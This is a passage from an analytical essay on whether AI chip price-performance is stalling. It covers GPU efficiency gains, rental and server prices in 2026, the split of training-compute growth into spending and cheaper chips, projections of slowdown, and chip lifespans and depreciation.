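32 (shorter numbers) × 12.5 (more complex instructions) × 3 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) × 2 (chip area) = 4,800.

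An earlier version, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), covered a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. It credited shorter numbers with a factor of 16, instructions with 12.5 and the manufacturing process with 2.5. Smaller transistors therefore contributed very little in both versions. A threefold gain in twelve years is one doubling every seven and a half years.

Dally explained the other factors in a talk transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Fetching and decoding one instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and addition takes about 1.5. An old GPU therefore used about 95% of this energy on the overhead of fetching and decoding. A tensor-core instruction does 128 operations at once, which spreads the 30 picojoules across all of them, and in current chips the overhead is down to about 11% of the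 energy for the arithmetic. Removing the rest would save only about 10% of the total, so this source of improvement has nearly run out.

Shortening numbers can't go much further, since halving 4 bits twice leaves a single bit. Sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, doubles the speed only if half the numbers in the model are zeros. The extra area comes from joining two chips and selling them as one. That doubles performance per GPU but improves performance per dollar only if the second chip comes at a discount.

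Dally's slides also give peak figures for individual chips, which can be used to check what happened after 2018. The last column below halves the A100 and H100 figures once and the B200 figure three times to remove the effects of sparsity, 4-bit numbers and the second piece of silicon.

| Nvidia chip | Year | Headline figure (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit operations per piece of silicon, without sparsity |
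|---|---|---|---|
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 261 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 624 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 2,500 |

Without these one-off features, performance still rose nearly tenfold in six years, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. But almost all of that rise came before Blackwell, which improved on the H100 by only 25% with the same features excluded. The newer chips also use more electricity. Dally's 5,000-fold gain in performance comes with only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so power per chip must have risen about fourfold.

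This makes the jump in performance per dollar that Epoch found for Blackwell look less like an advance in technology. At 8 bits, a B200 does 2.5 times as many operations as an H100. Epoch finds that the GB200, which uses the same kind of GPU, delivers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar. The price per GPU must therefore have risen by only about 40%, though buyers got twice as much silicon. Nvidia may have paid less for manufacturing or accepted a smaller margin per piece of silicon. Either would benefit buyers, but Nvidia could not keep doing it indefinitely.

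Dally expects efficiency to improve by another factor of ten through better number formats, sparsity and data movement. Storing numbers as logarithms, for example, would make multiplication much easier and cut the relative rounding error from 13% to about 9%, but it would make addition harder. Dally works for the company that sells the chips, so his forecast deserves some caution, but he names specific improvements that are missing from Dettmers's list.

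### Fu's reply that current chips are underused

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chips) at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. His main point, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), is that the best training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak arithmetic capacity, and that running trained models often uses less than 10%. If engineers raised the training figure from 20% to 40%, each dollar spent on the same hardware would buy twice as much training.

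This is a strong argument that useful work per dollar can keep improving for some years, but it doesn't show that chips will keep improving. Going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, and nobody expects to reach 100%, so gains from better software will eventually run out too. Part of the room for improvement that Fu identifies also comes from training with 4-bit numbers, which is the last item on Dettmers's list.

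Dettmers and Fu debated this on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers blamed the physical difficulty of moving data to and from memory, while Fu pointed to unused capacity. These are partly the same problem, because arithmetic circuits sit idle when data arrives too slowly. FlashAttention's threefold speed-up of GPT-2 suggests that better software can sometimes recover a lot of this idle time, but we can't tell from one example how much more it could recover.

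Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware, since the models available in late 2025 were trained on older chips. He is probably right, which means some gains from chips already on the market had yet to show up in AI performance. If chips stopped improving, though, the lag would delay the effects by only a few years.

### What peak figures and card prices leave out

Epoch's series divides a chip's peak specified speed by the price of the chip or its card, so it leaves out the servers, networking, buildings, cooling and electricity that a buyer also needs. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* reports that performance per dollar for machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.1 years, but energy efficiency doubled only every 3.0 years. At those rates, the hardware cost of an operation falls about sevenfold in six years, while the energy it needs falls fourfold. Electricity then makes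 up a growing share of the total cost unless it gets cheaper.

Peak figures also don't account for the memory wall, and they can leave out improvements. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform assigns the memory-heavy and arithmetic-heavy parts of a model's work to different GPUs. This uses the hardware much more fully without changing its peak speed.

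To measure useful work more closely, Epoch built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on long tasks with many steps. Each request includes 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) that the system has already processed and about 1,000 new ones. A summary by the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that a GB300 can serve eight times as many of these requests as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold on this index, compared with 2.6-fold on peak 8-bit operations.

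Rental prices give a rough idea of the improvement per dollar. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the cloud company Nebius's hourly rates from October 2026 as $5.40 for an H200 and $9.50 for a B300, which uses the same generation of GPU as the GB300. Eight times the capacity for 1.8 times the rent would mean about 4.5 times as many requests per dollar.

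On this measure, there was no slowdown. But the index comes from a model of chip performance, and when Epoch tested it by running the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Epoch also expects a gain of only about 2.2-fold per GPU from the next step, Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200. Much of the eightfold gain may therefore be a one-time result of Blackwell fixing weaknesses in older chips that mattered little before agents became common.

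### Memory shortages and rental prices in 2026

Rent covers the server, the building and the electricity as well as the card, and it rises and falls with demand. In the first quarter of 2026, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses figures from the data company Ornn. Rents recovered in the spring. By October the H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, the B200 120% more and the H100 35% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

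The exact size of the rise is uncertain. The iXBT article also relies on Ornn but gives increases of 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. Advertised rates can also differ a lot from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53 in the same month.

Buying hardware also became more expensive. Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Dell, Lenovo and other manufacturers were raising AI server prices months after customers had signed contracts. One source put the increase for GPU servers at 20 to 30% or more. Prices at least tripled for equipment built around ordinary processors. Memory makes up much of the cost of that equipment, which suggests that scarce memory was an important cause. Nebius likewise raised its charge for memory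 by about 41% and its charge for GPUs by 17 to 21%.

A 30% rise in server prices cancels about eight months of improvement at Epoch's rate of 49% a year, or almost a year's at the older rate. Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025, so it does not include the increase. Quoting 49% as the current rate leaves out a year in which many buyers got less computing for their money.

This was a shortage rather than a technical stall, because a newer chip still offers more computing per dollar than an older one available on the same day. Nebius's October rates were $8.50 an hour for a B200 and $4.50 for an H100. The B200 costs 1.9 times as much but does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations, so it offers about 30% more computing per dollar. For users who can switch to 4-bit numbers, it offers about 2.6 times as much per dollar.

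A shortage also raises the price of chips that haven't changed, and in 2026 even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. A B300 system selling for about $600,000 elsewhere had reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, where export rules restrict supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that B300 rents outside China rose from $4.55 to $7.72 an hour in a year, then fell to $7.19 in November. New American restrictions on Chinese customers had left data centres in Asia with spare capacity, which they were trying to sell to American buyers.

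For a laboratory with a fixed budget, however, the cause of high prices matters less than how long they last. If a shortage kept prices up for ten years, the laboratory would be no better off than if chips had stopped improving. One year of high prices is far less serious, and prices would stay high only if demand kept growing faster than manufacturers could add factories.

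## How much of the growth in compute came from cheaper chips

Even before the shortages of 2026, AI companies increased training compute mainly by spending more. By the most direct measure, cheaper chips accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the growth. The harm to general methods if computing stopped getting cheaper depends on this share.

### Two ways to split up the growth

The compute in a training run can be written as

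training compute = cost of the run × operations per dollar.

Cost here means the cost of chip time, as if the developer rented every chip by the hour. A run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much, so the cost already includes running time, which was a separate factor in the earlier formula. Operations per dollar grow at the same rate as price-performance if chips last as long as before and developers use them equally well.

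The same compute is also

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × duration × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves. Both formulas are true by definition. The second is often easier to fill in, because developers sometimes publish how many chips they used and for how long, but seldom what they paid. It doesn't isolate the effect of cheaper chips, though. A new chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive doubles the speed per chip without changing the operations per dollar at all.

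### Epoch AI's breakdown since 2018

Epoch AI applied the second formula to leading models released since 2018 and fitted a separate trend to each factor. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Because growth rates multiply, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its growth rate.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
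| Duration | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | |

The three factors multiply to 3.65, not 4.17, because some data are missing. Epoch may know the number of chips for one model and only the duration for another, so it estimated each trend from a somewhat different set of models. For the models where it knows all three factors, their product grows 4.27-fold a year, and the difference between that and the direct estimate is not statistically significant.

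Utilisation could also explain some of the gap. Epoch found that it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would bring the product up to 4.0. But Epoch left utilisation out because it had figures for only 22 models and the interval around its growth estimate includes no growth.

The breakdown is fairly stable when Epoch changes the sample. If Epoch includes only the top five models instead of the top ten, the share of growth from using more chips rises from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. That is a large change for one extra year, possibly because Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017.

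### The part that came from price

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. By the first formula, operations per dollar must have grown by a factor of 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.43, each year, which is close to the price-performance trends in the previous section. Cheaper computing therefore accounts for 22% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale, or 25% using Epoch's measured rate of 1.49 for chips since 2023.

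Epoch puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At these rates, higher spending accounts for a factor of about 1,300 and cheaper computing for a factor of about 8.

As these figures suggest, AI companies got most of their extra compute by buying more chips, not better ones. But a factor of 8 still matters for the industry's largest projects. If chips had stayed the same, a company wanting today's largest run would have had to pay about eight times as much for it and find buildings and electricity for the additional hardware.

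The two factors also influence each other. A company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a training run will consider how good a model the money would buy. If computing had not become cheaper, spending might have grown less, so 22% could understate the importance of price. It could also overstate it, because a company determined to keep up with its rivals might have spent even more to make up for getting less computing per dollar. We can't tell from the formulas which is right.

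### Limits on longer runs and bigger clusters

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but this source of growth is close to running out. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the run.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. The developer can start now with today's chips and methods, or start later with better ones but less time. Waiting a little longer costs some running time but makes the rest of the run more efficient. In a simple model where the developer can't upgrade during the run, these effects balance when

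best duration in years = 1 ÷ ln(yearly improvement).

Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, for a combined improvement of 4.05-fold a year. The best duration for a training run is then 1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer who started more than 8.6 months before the finish date would end up with a worse model than a competitor who waited.

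Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. On that trend they reach the limit around May 2027, although Epoch's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. The model is a simplification, because developers can add new chips partway through a run. Even so, duration can't grow at this rate for long, since a nine-month run in 2027 would become a four-year run by 2032.

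A stall would relax this limit slightly. If algorithms were the only thing still improving, the best duration would be 1 ÷ ln(3) years, or about 11 months. Running the same chips longer would then give developers a one-time gain of about 27% in compute.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing makes up the difference, Epoch's 4.17-fold growth falls to about 2.7-fold. Developers can compensate by adding chips faster, but only to a point. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger clusters take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical, and the largest data centres can take longer still. This matters most if investors want to see the results of one cluster before they pay for the next. If each step is a tenfold increase, lengthening the gap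 between steps from one year to two cuts annual growth from tenfold to 3.2-fold.

One company's computing power also can't grow faster than the world's indefinitely, because its share of the total would have to keep rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At those rates, a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute would have all of it in eight years. Long before then, its growth would depend on how quickly the world's stock of chips grew.

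### Four scenarios for a thousandfold increase

We can use the first formula to calculate the effect of a stall. Suppose spending on the largest run either grows 2.5-fold a year or stays flat, and price-performance either grows 1.4-fold a year or stays flat. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in training compute would take in each case.

| | Price-performance grows 1.4× a year | Price-performance is flat |
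|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 2.5× a year | 5.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Spending is flat | 20.5 years | never |

In each case, the number of years compute takes to grow 1,000-fold is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the combined annual growth rate. With both factors growing, for example, compute rises 3.5-fold a year, so it takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(3.5) = 5.5 years.

A stall delays the increase by only two years if spending keeps growing, but it ends growth in compute if spending is already flat. The two-year delay in the top row understates the effect of a stall because the row doesn't show how much money is involved. If the largest run costs $500 million today, a run with a thousand times the compute would cost about $78 billion with improving chips and $500 billion without them.

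It is more realistic to assume that spending grows for a while and then stops. Suppose it rises 2.5-fold a year until it is 100 times today's level, which takes about five years. Compute still reaches 1,000 times today's level after 6.8 years if chips keep improving, but it levels off at 100 times if they don't.

If chips stopped getting cheaper, most of the effect would come after budgets reached their limit. Sutton's argument would then start to fail, even if it is read as depending on the amount of compute rather than its price.

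### Nesov's projection of a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (2025), by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, estimates when that ceiling might arrive. It adds up the chips in the largest systems for training AI models and the full costs of those systems, including servers and buildings. The figures for 2028 and 2030 extend the trend.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
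|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projected | not given | $770 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of the largest system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Between 2024 and 2026, its cost rises about 2.35-fold a year, and computing power per dollar rises about 1.42-fold a year. Nesov considers spending $140 billion "borderline plausible" but thinks nobody will pay $770 billion by 2030 unless AI has become far more capable.

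Computing power grows 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028, or 2,000-fold in total. If spending then stays at its 2028 level, growth comes only from better price-performance and falls to about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase takes 22 years, until about 2050.

This projection shows a severe slowdown even though it assumes that chips keep improving on trend. When a reader asked what would happen if chips stopped improving, Nesov replied that the slowdown of 2030 to 2050 would be even stronger. He added that spending would probably still grow somewhat as more people adopted AI, and that other parts of a data centre might still get cheaper.

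In the same discussion, Nesov accepted that spending might grow by about 10% a year after 2028, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. With the same growth in spending but no improvement in price-performance, that increase would take 80 years.

Another reader thought that chips would get cheaper as Nvidia's profit margins shrank. Nesov answered that removing those margins could cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would save only 2.8 of the 22 years.

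A more serious objection is that price-performance depends partly on spending. Chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so if spending on AI chips stopped growing, chips might also stop improving. The 20.5 years in the scenario table would then be too optimistic. Nesov thought this was possible but uncertain, because chip improvements take many years to reach the market and the enormous spending of the 2020s may still produce better chips in the 2030s. This reply is reasonable for the first few years after spending levels off, but it gets weaker the longer the plateau lasts.

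### Nesov's spending path compared with late 2026

More money is available than Nesov's projection might suggest. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together put over $210 billion into capital spending (buildings and equipment) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion. The difference probably comes from how each source counts Amazon's leases.

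Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Each planned to spend roughly as much that year as Nesov's 2028 training system would cost, or more. The system projected for 2030 would cost slightly more than the four companies' combined $720–740 billion.

Companies don't spend all of this money on training, so the 2028 system would be harder to afford than this comparison suggests. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and cloud companies rent much of their capacity to customers and need chips to run models they have already trained. A company could reach Nesov's $140 billion by moving more of its budget into training, but it would have to give up some of these other uses.

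Actual data centres give a more direct check on Nesov's projections. His 2026 system equals about 1.0 to 1.25 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million, so his projection for 2026 was about right, perhaps a little low. His 2028 system would equal 15 million H100s. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion, one of the largest sites under construction, to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, about a quarter of that. Developers could still reach 15 million by spreading a training run over several sites, but a system that large may well arrive after 2028. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects training compute to keep growing fairly fast until 2029–2031, when each AI company would be spending about $100 billion a year on training and running models.

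Companies are also finding it harder to pay for this growth out of their own income. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after running costs and capital spending. Finance.ua reports that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

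Spending can keep rising after cash flow turns negative. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan", and the company expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. But companies that rely on borrowing need lenders to keep believing that AI will earn enough to repay them, and lenders could quickly lose that confidence.

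Capital spending is already growing more slowly than the scenarios assumed. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, roughly 40% more than in 2026. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the large cloud companies, which would be about 60% more than in 2026 if it covers the same four. Spending on the largest training runs can grow faster than total capital spending for a few years by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

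If chips stopped improving, growth in compute would be delayed more when spending was growing slowly. If spending on the largest run grew by 60% a year instead of 150%, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 8.6 years with improving chips and 14.7 years without them. The stall would then add about six years instead of two.

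## More chip factories and longer-lived chips

Developers can use chips they bought in earlier years alongside new ones, so the world's computing capacity would still rise for several years if chips stopped improving and spending on them stopped growing. The size of the increase would depend on how many chips factories made each year and how long operators kept them running.

### How the stock grows after output freezes

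The compute stock is the total capacity of all the chips in working order. Each year it changes according to

new stock = old stock + capacity of new chips − capacity of retired chips.

Suppose the yearly output of chip factories, measured in operations per second, has been doubling every year and is now F. If chips last four years, the stock is F + F/2 + F/4 + F/8, or about 1.9F. If output then stays at F, next year's chips replace the oldest ones, which have a capacity of only F/8, so the stock rises to 2.75F. It keeps rising until chips from all four years have the same capacity, three years after output stops growing. If chips last eight years, the stock rises for seven years.

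| Years after output freezes | Stock if chips last 4 years | Stock if chips last 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9F | 2.0F |
| 1 | 2.75F | 3.0F |
| 3 | 4F | 4.9F |
| 5 | 4F | 6.75F |
| 7 | 4F | 8F |

After that, each year's new chips only replace the ones that retire, so the stock stops growing. Growth slows long before then. In the eight-year case, the stock doubles in two years but takes another five to double again. The total gain is about fourfold, which is roughly how much the compute in leading training runs has been growing every year. On a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, four times the compute cuts the remaining error by about 7%.

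Output has recently grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If output grew 2.5-fold a year until it froze, the stock at that point would be only about 1.6F with four-year chips or 1.7F with eight-year chips. It would then grow about 2.5-fold with four-year chips and 4.8-fold with eight-year chips.

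Assuming that chip output stays fixed is more pessimistic than assuming that computing stops getting cheaper, because factories can make more chips even if the chips don't improve. If price-performance had stayed flat since 2024 and spending on chips had grown as it did, the computing capacity added each year would still have grown about 1.7-fold a year.

### Why operators retire chips that still work

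Cloud companies mostly retire chips that still work. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google and Microsoft retired Nvidia's K80 from their clouds at about seven years. Microsoft retired the V100 at eight years and Google retired the P100 at nine, and none of the three was retired because the chips had stopped working. Nvidia had also dropped support for the V100's generation from its main programming software in August 2025.

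Operators stop using chips for the largest training runs much earlier. Epoch AI examined the five designs since the V100 that are no longer used in such runs and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last leading model trained on it. After that, operators can still use the chips to train smaller models or run finished ones.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that, in principle, an operator should switch a chip off when running it costs more than its output earns. Old chips still earn much more than they cost to run. According to Zeoli, a six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to keep running, mostly for space in a data centre.

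An operator short of power or space has more reason to replace old chips, because they take up slots that better ones could use. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke describes a newer chip that supposedly draws twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work. Replacing A100s with it would give 2.5 times the work from the same power supply. Similarly, Goedecke writes that Oak Ridge National Laboratory could have kept its Titan supercomputer running, but shut it down because the money and maintenance effort were better spent on its successor.

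A stall would remove most of these reasons. If next year's chip did no more work per dollar, per watt or per square metre, operators would gain nothing by replacing a working chip. Nvidia would also have less reason to drop support for old designs. But energy efficiency might keep improving after price-performance had stalled, in which case operators short of power would still replace working chips.

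Operators who keep their old chips need new buildings and power for the new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, a stock of chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s draws over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the data centre. Four times as many of the same chips would draw over 40 gigawatts.

### How often chips fail

Chips would still fail if computing stopped getting cheaper. Published failure rates range from under 1% a year to 30%, partly because sources count different things as failures. *How long can Big Tech’s AI bet really last?* (2025) attributes a figure of about 9% a year to David Bader, a professor of data science. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs or their memory caused 220 stoppages in 54 days, which works out to the same rate. But Zeoli points out that Meta counted interrupted jobs, and that a restart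 fixes most memory errors.

Operators physically replace far fewer cards. Zeoli puts the annual replacement rate on Delta, a cluster in Illinois, at 0.36% for A100s and 0.82% for H100s, though by his figures the H100 rate comes from only two cards. Delta's chips are also fairly lightly used. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that the A100s were busy about 51% of the time and the H100s, then still new, about 20%.

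Oak Ridge's V100s are better evidence of how chips hold up under heavy use. According to Zeoli, 27,756 of them ran at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. Cards can also fail in other ways, so the full failure rate must be somewhat higher.

Failures also reduce capacity even when no card is permanently lost. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system would need 5 to 20% more GPUs than its work requires, to make up for those that are temporarily unavailable.

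The highest figure comes from *GATE*, the economic model of AI automation, which removes 30% of the compute stock every year. The rate is based on the Titan supercomputer, where GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That rate looks far too high even for Titan. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) count 4,220 failures among 19,319 cards in the older batch, so 78% of those cards had no recorded failure.

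*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, with recorded failures of roughly 4% a year. The machine had 18,688 GPU positions but used more than 30,000 GPUs over its life, so the operators must have replaced many that hadn't failed. Counting every replacement as a failure raises the rate to only about 11% a year.

Titan's problems may not carry over to newer machines either. Min and colleagues note that both main kinds of failure were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit boards. Reliability also depended on how well heat escaped, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, and *SSH-Net* (2026) found lower survival in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom, where the cold air came in.

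If 4% of chips failed each year, the stock in the eight-year example would level off at about 7F instead of 8F, or at about 5.9F if 9% failed. The estimate for chips much older than eight years is little more than a guess, because wear could raise the failure rate and hardly anyone has run AI chips that long.

### The dispute over depreciation

Companies depreciate a chip, spreading its cost over the years they expect to use it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. A company that assumes a longer life therefore reports higher profits, at least while it is buying a lot of chips.

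Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from three to four years in January 2020, according to theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation*. Other large technology companies also chose longer lives until 2025. That year, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own again, National Law Review reports. Meta's increase to 5.5 years cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026).

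In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He considers it realistic to depreciate the chips over two to three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* similarly argues for one to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they stay useful that long.

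The claim that chips physically wear out within three years has a very weak source. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's tweet quoting an unnamed Google architect, apparently from a paid interview. The critics' better argument is that chips become obsolete. Nvidia used to release new chips every 18 to 24 months and now does so every year (Fortune, 2025). By Zeoli's figures, the rent for an A100 has fallen about 18% a year since 2020, and an H100 bought in 2023 earns half of its six-year income in the first two years.

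The market in 2026 suggested that chips would stay useful for longer. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that B200s were selling at 158% of their original price, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought a supposed four-year cycle was "probably" eight years or more. But Huang sells the chips, Meta reports higher profits when it assumes they last longer, and the shortage had raised the value of every chip.

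Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset* reports that some banks assume a chip will hold its value as collateral for only three to four years, while Nvidia suggests up to ten. The banks lose money if they overestimate, so their figure deserves some weight, although a low figure also helps them ask for better terms.

A stall would undermine Burry's position, because his two to three years is a replacement cycle, and operators replace chips mainly to get better ones. It would also make computing cheaper in a way that price-performance doesn't measure. Suppose an H100 costs $40,000 including its share of the server, runs 6,132 hours a year and costs $0.40 an hour to operate, as Zeoli assumes. Before interest and repairs, an hour of use costs about $2.03 over four years and about $1.22 over eight. That is a 40% saving, but an owner can't keep getting it by doubling the chip's life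 again and again.

### Factories, lithography machines, packaging and memory

Building factories is the slowest way to get more chips. A leading-edge factory typically takes about three years or more to build and bring into full production. A company that decided to build one in late 2026 would get few chips from it before 2030.

Chip output can still jump before new factories are ready. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were also faster. A chip factory takes more than three months to build, so Broadcom must have drawn on capacity that already existed or was nearly ready.

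AI companies can also outbid the makers of phones and laptops for existing factory capacity. If AI chips took up a quarter of the world's advanced chip production, switching the rest to AI chips would quadruple their output, and any further growth would need new factories.

Those factories would need EUV machines, which only ASML makes. ASML depends on specialised suppliers, such as Zeiss for the mirrors, so it can't expand quickly either. A stall could help a little, because chipmakers could build copies of their existing lines with the money they normally spend on refitting lines for the next generation.

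Advanced packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. It uses much coarser patterns than the processor does, so manufacturers can add capacity faster. Memory production is harder to expand. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and it competes with ordinary memory for space in the same factories, which contributed to the price rises of 2026. A finished AI chip needs all three, so if the output of processors and packaging doubled but memory grew by 30%, manufacturers could make only 30% more chips of the same design.

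It is hard to say how fast output could grow over decades. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If factories made 30% more chips every year and the chips never improved, the stock would eventually grow by 30% a year too, and a thousandfold increase would take about 26 years.

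### Whether prices would fall without better chips

Prices might fall during a stall even without better technology. If a factory doesn't become outdated, its owner can spread its cost over more years. Suppose equipment and buildings make up half the cost of a wafer when the owner writes them off over five years. If the owner could use them for fifteen, that part of the cost would fall by two-thirds and the wafer would cost a third less.

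Designs would last longer too, but this matters much less for AI chips. If a design costs $1 billion and the company sells two million chips, design adds $500 to the cost of each chip. If the design stayed in use long enough to sell ten million, that would fall to $100, a saving of $400 on a product that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Competition would probably reduce costs more. A rival two years behind Nvidia never catches up while Nvidia keeps improving its chips, but if progress stalled, the rival would be selling an equivalent chip two years later. Nesov estimated that this would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%. Even if longer-lived factories then cut the remaining cost by a third, a dollar would buy only about 3.7 times as much computing, which is less than four years' progress at 1.4-fold a year.

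The third mechanism is learning. The cost of many products falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If this were 20% for chips, costs would fall by 20% a year while output doubled every year, because the total ever made would double too. If output then froze, the next three doublings of the total would take two, four and eight years, so costs would fall by about half in fourteen years.

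Part of this learning is reducing defects, which has a clear limit. In the earlier example, where 45% of large chips had no defects, eliminating all defects would cut the cost of each good chip by 55%, the most that reducing defects could save.

Chips have sometimes become cheaper without improving. By Epoch AI's ratios, the H100 gave about 25% more performance per dollar at its 2025 price than at its 2023 price, so the same chip became about 20% cheaper after inflation. But Nvidia had started selling the better Blackwell chips by then, which would have pushed down the H100's price, and a stall would remove that pressure. Older manufacturing processes don't always get cheaper. During the 2021 chip shortage, TSMC raised its prices for chips made with them, although it had bought much of the equipment years earlier.

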